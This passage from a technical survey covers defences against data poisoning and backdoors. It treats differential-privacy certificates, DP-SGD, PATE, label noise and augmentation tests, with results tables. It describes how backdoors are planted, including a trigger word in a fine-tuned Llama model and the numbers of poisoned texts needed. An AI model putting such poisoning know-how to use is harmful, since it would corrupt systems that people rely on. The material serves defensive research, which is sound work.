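1. Train many private models on the same data, each with fresh noise.
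2. Run all of them on the input and count the votes.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit $p_1$ on the winner's true vote share and an upper limit $p_2$ on the runner-up's, with a chosen level of confidence.
4. Find the largest number of changes to the data that could not put the runner-up ahead.

Suppose that $p_1$ is 90%, $p_2$ is 5% and δ is zero. At most 10% of models vote against the winner, and *k* changes can raise that share to at most 10% × e<sup>*k*ε</sup>. They can raise the runner-up's share to at most 5% × e<sup>*k*ε</sup>. The winner stays ahead as long as

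$$1-0.10\,e^{k\varepsilon} > 0.05\,e^{k\varepsilon}$$

which means that e<sup>*k*ε</sup> must be less than 6.67. With ε = 0.1 for one example, the prediction has a certificate for 18 changes. With ε = 1 it has one for a single change, and with ε = 8 it has none.

The full method also allows for δ. A procedure doesn't have just one valid pair of ε and δ, since for each ε there is a smallest δ that works. This curve, δ(ε), is the procedure's privacy profile, and the defender calculates it for groups of the size to be certified. According to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, the prediction is safe if

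$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)>1$$

This follows from rearranging the definition of differential privacy. If an outcome has probability *p* on the clean data, its probability on the poisoned data is at least e<sup>−ε</sup>(*p* − δ). The left-hand term is therefore the smallest share of votes the winner could have after poisoning, and the other term is the smallest share of models that would not vote for the runner-up. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the winner still has more votes than the runner-up. The defender may use the most favourable ε in each term, including negative values, because the guarantee holds for all of them.

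DPA fits the same formula. Choosing one of *N* partitions at random and training on it is a randomised procedure, and *R* changes to the data can affect at most a share *R*/*N* of the possible choices. This gives δ(0) = *R*/*N*. With ε = 0, the condition becomes

$$p_1-p_2>\frac{2R}{N}$$

which is DPA's familiar rule that the certificate is half the winner's lead.

### A mistake in an earlier certificate

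*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) used differential privacy to derive certificates for federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) certified individual predictions of models trained with DP-SGD on a single dataset. They trained 1,000 small networks on all of MNIST and another 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 they trained 500 networks, each on 10,000 images.

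On Fashion-MNIST, Liu and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 52.21% at a budget of 80 changes, compared with at most 27.23% for bagging, DPA and an older method based on differential privacy. They also found that averaging the models' scores for each class, instead of counting votes, gave larger certificates for the clearest images but smaller ones for moderately clear images.

The proof behind these numbers has a gap. Liu and colleagues used a direct group calculation that treats the *r* changed examples as one block. They correctly gave the probability that a batch contains any of these examples as 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*r*</sup>, but then assumed that the block could shift the sum of gradients by at most *L*, however many of its examples were in the batch. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* objects that the possible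 shift grows with the number of changes. The objection is sound, because two poisoned examples in one batch can push the sum in the same direction and shift it by 2*L*. Ganesh's calculation includes this effect.

The error in the Fashion-MNIST result can be estimated roughly. With 80 poisoned examples among 60,000 and batches of about 128, about 15.7% of batches contain at least one poisoned example and 1.3% contain two or more. Liu and colleagues' analysis therefore allows an average shift of 0.157*L* per step, but the true maximum is 0.171*L*. When the noise is large, the guarantee depends mainly on this average, so the certificates at 80 changes are probably close to correct. At 500 changes, the analysis would understate the average shift by nearly 40%. None of the published certificates for more than one change has a valid proof, and the largest are the least reliable.

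The 2026 paper first repairs the proof in the simplest way, by letting the block shift the sum by *rL*, which is equivalent to dividing the noise by *r*. The resulting certificate is valid but very conservative, because for 80 changes it treats every batch that contains any poison as if it contained all 80 poisoned examples.

### Counting additions and removals separately

The paper's better method counts how many of the changed examples are in each batch and also separates examples that the attacker added from those the attacker removed. Suppose there are $r_+$ additions and $r_-$ removals. In the worst case, the added examples pull the sum of gradients one way and the removed examples would have pulled it the other way. Measured in units of *L*, the distributions to compare at each step are

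$$P=\sum_{i=0}^{r_-}\binom{r_-}{i}q^i(1-q)^{r_--i}\,\mathcal N(i,\sigma^2)$$

$$Q=\sum_{j=0}^{r_+}\binom{r_+}{j}q^j(1-q)^{r_+-j}\,\mathcal N(-j,\sigma^2)$$

*P* describes training on the clean data, where the batch contains *i* of the removed examples. *Q* describes training on the poisoned data, where the batch contains *j* of the added examples. $\mathcal N(i,\sigma^2)$ is a bell curve centred at *i* with standard deviation σ.

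To certify a prediction against *R* changes, the defender follows these steps:

1. List every way to divide *R* into additions and removals. There are *R* + 1 of them, from all removals to all additions.
2. For each division, calculate how distinguishable *P* and *Q* are after one step, then combine the result over all the training steps. Google's open-source differential privacy library can do this numerically.
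3. Work out the privacy profile and check the certificate condition.
4. Certify the prediction only if every division passes.

As in DPA, replacing an example uses up two changes.

Checking each division between additions and removals separately gives a stronger guarantee than using one profile for all of them. A single profile would have to take the largest δ at each ε, which might come from 100 additions at one ε and from 50 additions and 50 removals at another. The defender would then be guarding against a combination that no attacker could produce.

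The paper proves that no method can certify a stronger guarantee from the vote shares and the DP-SGD settings alone. The certificate may still be too cautious for a real model. Ganesh points out that group-privacy calculations of this kind are exact for an observer who sees the weights after every step. A poisoner needs to influence only the final model, and the gradients of real images rarely all point in the worst direction.

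### Comparison with DPA

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* compares the method with DPA on CIFAR-10 (100 partitions) and MNIST (100, 150 and 200 partitions). All the models started from the same ImageNet-pretrained network, which the defender has to trust. The private models trained for eight passes through the data with σ = 3 and batches of about 128. More passes weakened the certificates because training then uses each poisoned example more often. The paper reports an improvement over the earlier analysis of DP-SGD, not over DPA.

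An approximation from the same paper shows how the two defences compare when their vote shares are equal. With this much noise, sampling an example with probability *q* and adding noise σ has almost the same effect as always including the example and adding noise σ/*q*. After *T* steps, the certificate is then roughly the largest whole number *R* for which

$$R<\frac{\sigma}{q\sqrt T}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}{2}$$

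Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take about 3,125 steps, which makes the first fraction about 21. The resulting certificates are:

| Winner's and runner-up's vote shares | DP-SGD, approximate certificate | DPA with 100 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 8 | 15 |
| 90% and 5% | 30 | 42 |
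| All models agree | 51, with 1,000 models | 50 |

DPA has the advantage when the vote is close, and the two defences are about equal when it is unanimous. On MNIST, 1,000 unanimous private models would certify about 56 changes, while DPA with 200 partitions can certify up to 100. The table doesn't show which defence has the higher certified accuracy, because the vote shares will differ in practice. Each private model trains on all 50,000 photographs, though with heavy noise, whereas each DPA base model trains on only 500.

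The number of models limits the private certificate even when they all agree. If 1,000 models vote the same way, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the winner's true share is at least 99.3%. With 100 models, this lower bound drops to 93.3%, and the certificate for CIFAR-10 falls from 51 to 31. With 10,000 models, the certificate rises to only 67.

Private certificates therefore take much more computation than DPA's. The 100 DPA base models for CIFAR-10 each trained on 500 photographs for at most 400 passes, for a total of at most 20 million image gradients. The private models used 50 randomly altered copies of every photograph at each step to recover some accuracy. Training 1,000 of them for eight passes would take 20 billion image gradients, a thousand times as many. The defender can train the models in parallel, but certifying a new input requires votes from all of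 them. Liu and colleagues expected their version to suit only systems that are especially sensitive to attack.

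## How private training performs against real backdoors, and what it costs

At ε = 8, Ma and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out a successful attack with a single poisoned example. In one test, a language model trained at that setting resisted an attack with 67 poisoned examples but not one with a few thousand. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about how much DP-SGD helps in practice and whether the protection comes from the privacy noise or from clipping.

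### Larger gradients from poisoned examples

Clipping has the most effect on examples whose gradients are unusually large. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested whether poisoned examples have such gradients. They overlaid coats on Fashion-MNIST pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added 100 of these images to 10,800 clean ones. The poisoned gradients were larger than the clean ones and pushed the model in an opposing direction. The difference grew when the researchers retrained an already trained model, because images that a model has already learned produce only small gradients.

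To create a backdoor, Hong and colleagues put a white square in the corner of some images, labelled them "coat" and retrained a network with them. The gradients of these images were at first larger than those of clean images, but the difference faded as the network learned the square. Clipping therefore has to work early, while these gradients are still unusually large. They did not test whether DP-SGD stops this backdoor.

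They did test private training against label flipping, against an attack by Steinhardt and others that aims to ruin overall accuracy, and against a clean-label attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen input. "Accuracy loss" in the table is relative, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as 10%.

| Attack | Model and data | No defence | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
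| Label flipping, 40% poison | Logistic regression, dresses and coats | 2.8% accuracy loss | 1.1% | Worse than clipping only |
| Steinhardt's attack, 40% poison | Same | 17.8% accuracy loss | Up to 21.7% | About the same as no defence |
| One clean-label example | Logistic regression, shopping records | 46.58% success | 9.33% | 8.97% |
| One clean-label example | Small network, CIFAR-10 | 50% success | 21% | 21.21% |
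| Several clean-label examples | Logistic regression, shopping records | 100% success | Over 94% | 7.14% |

Some of these successes greatly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone lowered clean accuracy by 48% in relative terms, while a setting with noise gave the same protection with a loss of 15%. Against several clean-label examples, the noise that stopped the attack also cut the model's accuracy by about three quarters.

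Clipping limits each example's influence separately, so an attacker can compensate by adding more poisoned examples. As Hong and colleagues tightened the clipping limit from 8 to 0.1, the average number of poisoned records needed for a successful clean-label attack rose from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attack still worked almost every time. Steinhardt's attack used 4,320 poisoned images, of which 3,970 were copies of the same coat. These copies all push the model in the same direction, so their small effects add up even after clipping.

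Noise can hide the gradients from poisoned examples, but DP-SGD adds the same amount throughout training. Clean gradients shrink as the model learns, so the noise increasingly hides them too.

### Does the noise help?

Many of the settings that worked for Hong and colleagues used too little noise for meaningful privacy. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) argued that privacy itself was not the defence. To test this without clipping, they used a private method that adds a single random term to the objective of logistic regression before training. As ε grows, the method turns into ordinary training, so any difference between the two comes from the privacy noise.

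The task was to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. For each of 100 target images, Oprea and Jagielski replaced five training examples with copies of the target under the wrong label. They scored the defence by the loss ℓ on the target, which measures how far the model is from the right answer:

$$V=\frac{\ell(\text{private, poisoned})-\ell(\text{ordinary, clean})}{\ell(\text{ordinary, poisoned})-\ell(\text{ordinary, clean})}$$

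A score of 0 means the defence undoes the attack, and 1 means it makes no difference. Increasing privacy worsened the median score from 9.2 at ε = 2 to 16.5 at ε = 1 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5.

The formula behind these scores compares a private model with an ordinary one, so it also counts damage that the noise would have done without any attack. Five copies shift the ordinary model only slightly on a dataset of this size, which makes the denominator small. The scores therefore don't mean that poison moved the private model 27 times as far as the ordinary one. Oprea and Jagielski defend the comparison by arguing that a wrong answer is equally wrong whether poison or noise caused it. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to adopt private training. Ma and colleagues' theorem instead compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data.

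Oprea and Jagielski next clipped gradients without adding noise. With a clipping limit of 0.2, the median score was 0.24 and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. But clipping at this limit beat ordinary training in only 60% of cases, and limits of 0.1 and 0.4 beat it in no more than about half. These results suggest that clipping can help, but they don't justify relying on it alone.

The experiment used a linear model and wrong labels on single images, so it is weak evidence about triggers in deep networks. Oprea and Jagielski cite work by Sun and others on federated learning, in which adding noise gave more protection than clipping alone.

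### Backdoors of different sizes

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested private training on the kind of backdoor used in BadNets. They put a 4 × 4 pixel patch on half of the training images in one class and relabelled those images as another class. On CIFAR-10 this is 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. For MNIST they trained a small network from scratch, and for CIFAR-10 they trained only the final layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Without a defence, the CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 91.24% and an attack success rate of 98.1%, and the MNIST model had a clean accuracy of 98.92% and an attack success rate of 100%.

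More noise lowered both the attack success rate and accuracy on clean data. The loss of accuracy depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent resisted the backdoor better than RMSProp, which adapts its step size, but lost slightly more accuracy.

The clipping limit had no consistent effect. With plain gradient descent and a noise multiplier (the σ of DP-SGD) of 5.6, its effect differed between learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. At the lower rate, tight clipping could make the model more vulnerable to the backdoor. Razmi and colleagues suspect that such a model can hardly learn ordinary images but still learns the patch, which is simple and always looks the same.

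The number of poisoned images mattered most. At ε = 1, DP-SGD stopped the attack completely when at most 10% of the class (500 images) carried the patch, and accuracy fell by about 10%. With more poisoned images, the attack success rate rose but accuracy hardly changed, so a defender who monitored only accuracy would not notice the defence failing.

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) found the same pattern in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 67,349 short texts to tell positive from negative film reviews. The trigger was the word "cf", inserted at a random position. Here the privacy guarantee measured by ε applies to a single text and its label.

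| Poisoned texts | Attack success, no defence | At ε = 8 | At ε = 1 | Clean accuracy at ε = 8 | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

The clean model's accuracy was 95.76%, so protecting against 67 poisoned texts at ε = 8 reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. DP-SGD would have looked like an excellent defence if it had been tested only against 67 poisoned texts, and useless if it had been tested only against 3,367.

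Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern with Ma and colleagues' theorem. The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but at these values of ε it guarantees meaningful protection against at most two poisoned examples, far fewer than 67. The two values of ε also gave similar protection despite their very different amounts of noise. This suggests that clipping provided much of the protection, although Waheed and colleagues did not test clipping alone.

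Their other explanation fits better. Clipping and noise can suppress a few dozen poisoned texts because they are outliers, but a few thousand form a group whose gradients all point the same way.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 50 to 90 examples were enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, and that the poisoned models still scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. In Waheed and colleagues' test, the attacker needed at least ten times as many poisoned texts to achieve the same success against DP-SGD. That helps when each planted text takes effort or risks discovery, but it does little against someone who controls a whole data source.

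### Teachers that vote on labels for a student

Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which gets its privacy from noisy votes:

1. Divide the private data into separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each.
2. Have the teachers vote on the label of each example in a public, unlabelled dataset.
3. Add random noise to the highest vote count, and discard the example if the result falls below a threshold.
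4. Add fresh noise to the votes for each remaining example, and use the winning class as its label.
5. Train a new model, the student, on these labels and deploy only the student.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 10,000 training images as the public dataset and divided the other 40,000 among 200 teachers. Some public images also carried the patch, so a successful attack would make the teachers mislabel those images and pass the backdoor to the student.

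PATE resisted the backdoor best when Razmi and colleagues removed all the noise, and with it any differential privacy. Most of the protection came from the threshold of 180 out of 200 votes, which discarded images on which the teachers disagreed, including many with the patch, and hardly reduced accuracy. Using more teachers also weakened the attack, but each teacher had less data and was less accurate. The noise in step 4 stopped the attack only at levels that also reduced accuracy. Even a noise level of 175 left ε at 4, because each of the 10,000 labels reveals a little about the private data.

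Razmi and colleagues therefore credit the voting structure. If the poison was spread evenly, each teacher had about ten patched images among its 200, so the defence can't have relied on most teachers being clean. Nearly all the teachers apparently failed to learn the trigger from so few examples, which matches what Wang and Feizi saw on ImageNet when the trigger was hard to learn.

PATE without noise resembles DPA, but DPA's certificate does not cover the student. One changed vote can move an image from 180 votes to 179, which removes it from the student's training data and may change the student's answer on another input. The student's advantage is that only one model has to run at prediction time.

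### Adding noise only to the labels

A patched image does no harm in this attack if the model doesn't link the patch to the attacker's label. Label differential privacy weakens that link. It uses the ordinary definition of differential privacy, except that the two datasets differ in one example's label and not in its image. Razmi and colleagues tested two methods:

- **LP-2ST** trains in two stages. It randomly replaces some labels in one part of the data and trains a first model on the result. For the rest of the data, it chooses each replacement label only from the classes that the first model considers likely, so fewer labels end up badly wrong.
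- **ALIBI** represents each label as a list of scores, one per class, and adds noise to the scores once, before training. During training it uses the model's own predictions to estimate which label was probably the original.

With half of the class poisoned, LP-2ST at ε = 1 cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.1% to 39%, with an accuracy of 78%. A patched image still looks like its original class, so the first model often rates that class as likely, and the random replacement can restore the correct label. ALIBI lowered accuracy and attack success in proportion.

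Razmi and colleagues then looked for the weakest privacy setting that kept attack success at or below 1% when 10% of the class was poisoned:

| Method | What ε protects | ε | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | One image and its label | 2 | 88.67% | 140 s |
| PATE | Nothing, since there is no noise | Infinite | 85.02% | 220 s |
| ALIBI | One label | 2 | 89.53% | 59 s |
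| LP-2ST | One label | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 s |

ALIBI is the most attractive of these for a defender who worries mainly about wrong labels. It took less than half as long to train as DP-SGD, which must compute and clip a separate gradient for every image. But results with label noise vary more between runs, so Razmi and colleagues averaged ten runs. ALIBI's guarantee also covers only changed labels. In clean-label poisoning the labels are already correct, so there is no reason to expect label noise to single out the altered images.

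### Choosing the settings

A defender can tune DP-SGD by planting a known backdoor in a trusted dataset, at several sizes, and measuring both attack success and clean accuracy. Batch normalisation, which would invalidate the guarantee, has to go first, and the choice of replacement matters a great deal. In Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, normalising each image's features in groups raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of one small network at ε = 3 from 55% to 66%. The other settings affect one another, and this order avoids most of the repeated work:

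1. **Batch size.** DP-SGD adds the same noise to the summed gradients however many examples there are, so a larger batch makes the noise relatively smaller. But with a fixed number of passes through the data, it also means fewer steps. When Mokhtari and colleagues went from 1,024 images to 4,096, accuracy improved in most tests on 224,316 chest X-rays but not on 35,126 eye photographs. A larger batch also raises the chance that any one step uses a given example, so the defender must recalculate ε.
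2. **Clipping limit.** With the noise switched off, start near the median gradient length, as Hong and colleagues did. Lower the limit until the planted attack weakens or clean accuracy starts to suffer.
3. **Noise.** Increase it until the planted attack fails or ε reaches its target. Hong and colleagues ruled out noise that cost more than 10% of the accuracy they had with clipping alone.
4. **Learning rate.** Tune this last, because clipping and noise both change which step size works best. If the planted attack becomes more successful as clipping gets tighter, the learning rate may be too low.

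For the last step, others can copy the method in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), which trained each configuration with seven learning rates, fitted a parabola to the final losses and took its lowest point. Stopping early may also help, since Razmi and colleagues found that DP-SGD resisted the patched images most in the first passes through the data.

Clipping and noise suppress whatever is unusual, including rare but legitimate examples. Oprea and Jagielski found that private models most often got wrong the digits that were easiest to attack, with a correlation of −0.83 between poisoning damage and private-model accuracy. They call harm to ordinary inputs "friendly fire" and measure it as the chance that a defence raises the loss on an input by more than a set amount.

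Average accuracy can hide this damage. In the test where clipping cost one percentage point of accuracy, the typical digit was unaffected, but for a quarter of the digits the loss rose in at least 84% of runs. A defender should therefore compare the private model with an ordinary one on trusted test data and look for these signs:

- Accuracy falls much further for a small class or group than for the rest.
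- Several private models, trained with fresh noise, repeatedly misclassify an input that the ordinary model gets right.
- A group of training examples keeps a high loss while the rest improve. These may be poison or rare cases, and somebody has to look at them to find out.

### Accuracy at a stated ε

Results for private image classifiers are comparable only if ε protects the same thing and the models had the same help from public data.

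| Task | Pretraining | What ε protects | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | None | One image and its label | 3 | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | None | One image and its label | 8 | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10, noise on outputs | None | One image, with public labels | 1 | 82.96% |
| CIFAR-10, noise on outputs | None | One image, with public labels | 4 | 88.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | One CIFAR-10 image and its label | 1 | 94.7% |
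| ImageNet | Another dataset | One ImageNet image and its label | 8 | 86.7% |

The 69.2% and 94.7% are from Mokhtari and colleagues. The 79.7%, measured on validation data, and the ImageNet result are from Google DeepMind (2022). Its researchers made deeper networks work with DP-SGD by using large batches, several altered copies of each image and better normalisation. Without pretraining, the same approach reaches only about 57% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.

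The results with noise on the outputs are from Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. Their method replaces the model's class probabilities with random ones and computes the loss from those. On average, the random probabilities are nearly equal across the ten classes and lean only slightly towards the model's own answer. The high accuracy does not make this a better poisoning defence. The guarantee assumes that labels are public, so it does not limit label flipping. The weight updates also depend on each image through the network's internal values, which get no noise or clipping of their own, so it is not obvious that the guarantee extends to the trained weights.

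Pretraining recovers most of the accuracy that DP-SGD loses, but ε then doesn't bound the effect of poison in the pretraining data. Pretraining also helps less when the private images look different from the public ones. Mokhtari and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to grade eye disease, and measured how well it ranked cases on a scale where 50% is chance. It scored 69% at ε = 1 and 81% at ε = 8, compared with 84% without privacy and 95% for the best non-private model.

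The unit that ε protects can also be smaller than what an attacker controls. For the chest X-rays, ε protected a single image, but the 64,540 patients had more than three images each on average. A hostile hospital or annotator could supply thousands of images.

### A language model trained privately from the start

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. One poisoned web page can therefore count as several changes.

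| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate the gap at about five years of progress, since GPT-2 dates from 2019. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so private training may not explain the whole gap.

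Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each step. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, but it was trained on roughly 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. *VaultGemma*, Google Research's announcement of the model, lists larger batches, more computation and less stable training as the main drawbacks of the noise.

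The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and found none that it continued from memory, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some. This shows that the model memorises little from single passages. The team did not test whether it learns a pattern repeated across many passages, which is how a backdoor is planted. At ε = 2, Ma and colleagues' theorem rules out a tenfold effect from one poisoned sequence but not from two or more, so any resistance to the 250 documents that backdoored ordinary language models would have to come from protection that the theorem does not guarantee.

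## Augmenting or cleaning the training inputs

Voting and differential privacy limit how much a poisoned example can affect the model. A defender can also change the example before training. A backdoor usually works only if the trigger appears intact, with the attacker's label, in enough training examples for the model to learn the association. Many clean-label attacks are even more fragile, because the attacker has tuned the altered images pixel by pixel. Mixing images, adding noise or redrawing them with a generative model can disrupt both kinds of attack.

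How well this works depends on the pattern. The BadNets patch is plainly visible. The clean-label attacks below are almost invisible, since they usually alter about 1% of the training images and change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 8 or 16. Four of them come up repeatedly:

- Witches' Brew, also known as gradient matching, alters images so that training on them moves the model in the same direction as training on one target photograph with the wrong label.
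- Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target photograph with altered images in the internal representations of a pretrained network. It works against defenders who fine-tune that network.
- Narcissus adds a faint trigger to images of the class that the attacker wants the model to predict.
- Sleeper Agent uses gradient matching to plant a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training images.

### Mixup, CutMix and MaxUp

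Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

$$\hat x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \hat y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. CutMix uses the same formula for the labels but pastes a rectangle from one image into the other:

$$\hat x=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j$$

*M* is 1 for the pixels that stay and 0 inside a randomly placed box, whose sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image.

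Suppose a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck has a 4 × 4 patch in one corner and is combined with a photograph of a deer. With λ = 0.75, mixup produces a faint deer over a strong truck, labelled 75% truck and 25% deer. The patch remains at three quarters of its strength and still predicts the label "truck". CutMix instead pastes a 16 × 16 piece of the deer photograph over the truck. If the piece covers the patch, the image has no patch but is still labelled 75% truck, so the model has to learn what a truck looks like.

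A related method, cutout, blacks out the box and keeps the original label. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains only on the copy that the model finds hardest:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{j\le m}\mathcal L(\tilde x_j,\theta)\Bigr]$$

where $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_m$ are the copies and $\mathcal L$ is the loss. With four copies, the defender has to run the model on all four before each update.

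These methods can also weaken attacks that have no visible patch. Such an attack has to make the model misclassify images in a small region around the target photograph while still classifying other nearby images correctly. Mixup trains the model to change its output gradually between one image and another, which makes it harder to create such a small region of error.

### The claim of no accuracy trade-off

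Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network. In their backdoor attack, 4 × 4 patches went on training images of one class, whose labels stayed correct. At test time, they put the patch on images of a different class. They averaged four runs. The extended version of the paper, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), *DP-InstaHide*, averaged 20:

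| Training | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

CutMix was less effective in the original four runs, which left attack success at 23% and 36%.

The 9% accuracy gain reported for CutMix in the 2020 abstract comes from the test with the whole class patched, where the attack had badly reduced accuracy. A model that can recognise trucks by their patch learns little else about them, so it fails on trucks without it. CutMix repaired this damage. When only a tenth of the class carried the patch, CutMix raised accuracy by less than one point.

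The claim that there is no trade-off is harder to defend for the Witches' Brew attack. Borgnia and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to 16 in 1% of the training images, and ran each attack on 20 target photographs. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepares the poison on a network trained with the same defence.

| Training | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean accuracy |
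|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

Mixup, CutMix and cutout reduced accuracy very little, but the attack still succeeded in about half the runs or more. The two augmentations that nearly stopped the basic attack reduced accuracy by 4.6 and 6.0 percentage points. Only MaxUp remained reasonably effective against the adaptive attack. With 20 targets, each success changes the attack's success rate by five percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix did relatively well against the adaptive attack because an attacker can't know where the cut will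 fall.

In *DP-InstaHide*, MaxUp beat the noisier DP-SGD on accuracy and resistance to the adaptive attack. But according to the appendix, the DP-SGD runs clipped the gradient of a whole batch because the network used batch normalisation. Clipping a batch does not limit the influence of any one example, so the results don't show how augmentation compares with proper DP-SGD. One table in the paper lists attack success of 86.25% for DP-SGD and 5% for four-way mixup, but only the DP-SGD figure is from an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack succeeded 55% of the time against four-way mixup.

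Results on other attacks varied. Both mixup and CutMix cut the success rate of Poison Frogs, an early clean-label attack, from 80% to 5%. The success rate of Convex Polytope, a forerunner of Bullseye Polytope, fell only from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix. On ImageNet, mixing four images reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew from 90% to 30%.

### Mixing plus noise

*DP-InstaHide* tries to give mixup a proof. The defender averages *k* randomly chosen images with equal weights, then adds random noise η to every pixel:

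$$z=\frac1k(x_1+\dots+x_k)+\eta$$

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution centred at zero with scale σ. Averaging *k* images reduces the effect of removing any one of them to 1/*k*, so the same noise hides that effect better.

The theorem states that producing *T* mixed images from *n* originals is differentially private, with δ = 0 and

$$\varepsilon=T\ln\Bigl(1-\frac kn+\frac kn\,e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Bigr)\le\frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

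The proof starts with a single mixed image. With probability 1 − *k*/*n*, the mix leaves out a given original, which then has no effect. With probability *k*/*n*, the mix includes the original, which can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$. Averaging the two cases gives the expression in brackets, and repeating the draw *T* times multiplies the logarithm by *T*.

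The paper concludes that *k*-way mixing gives a guarantee at least *k* times stronger than noise alone. This is true of a single mixed image, but a training set needs many, and each original goes into *k* of them on average, which cancels the gain. With *k* = 4, a noise scale σ of 16/255 and 50,000 mixed images from 50,000 originals, the formula gives an ε of about 211. Adding the same noise once to each original, without mixing, would give an ε of 1/σ, or about 16.

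Neither value offers useful protection, since even an ε of 8 guarantees almost nothing against poisoning. Drawing fresh mixes on each of 40 passes through the data would also make ε 40 times larger. The theorem also assumes that the differences between any two images, summed over all their pixels, total at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if each runs from 0 to 1, the total can reach 3,072, and the real ε is far larger than 211.

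The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Adding noise of scale 16/255 to MaxUp reduced the success rate of the adaptive Witches' Brew attack from 20% to 0%.

### Noise that the model can tolerate

Large random noise disrupts finely tuned poison but can also lower accuracy. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, looked for noise that does less harm. Their method has three steps:

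1. Train on the untrusted data for five passes, adding only random noise. The model has then begun to separate the classes but has not yet learned the poison.
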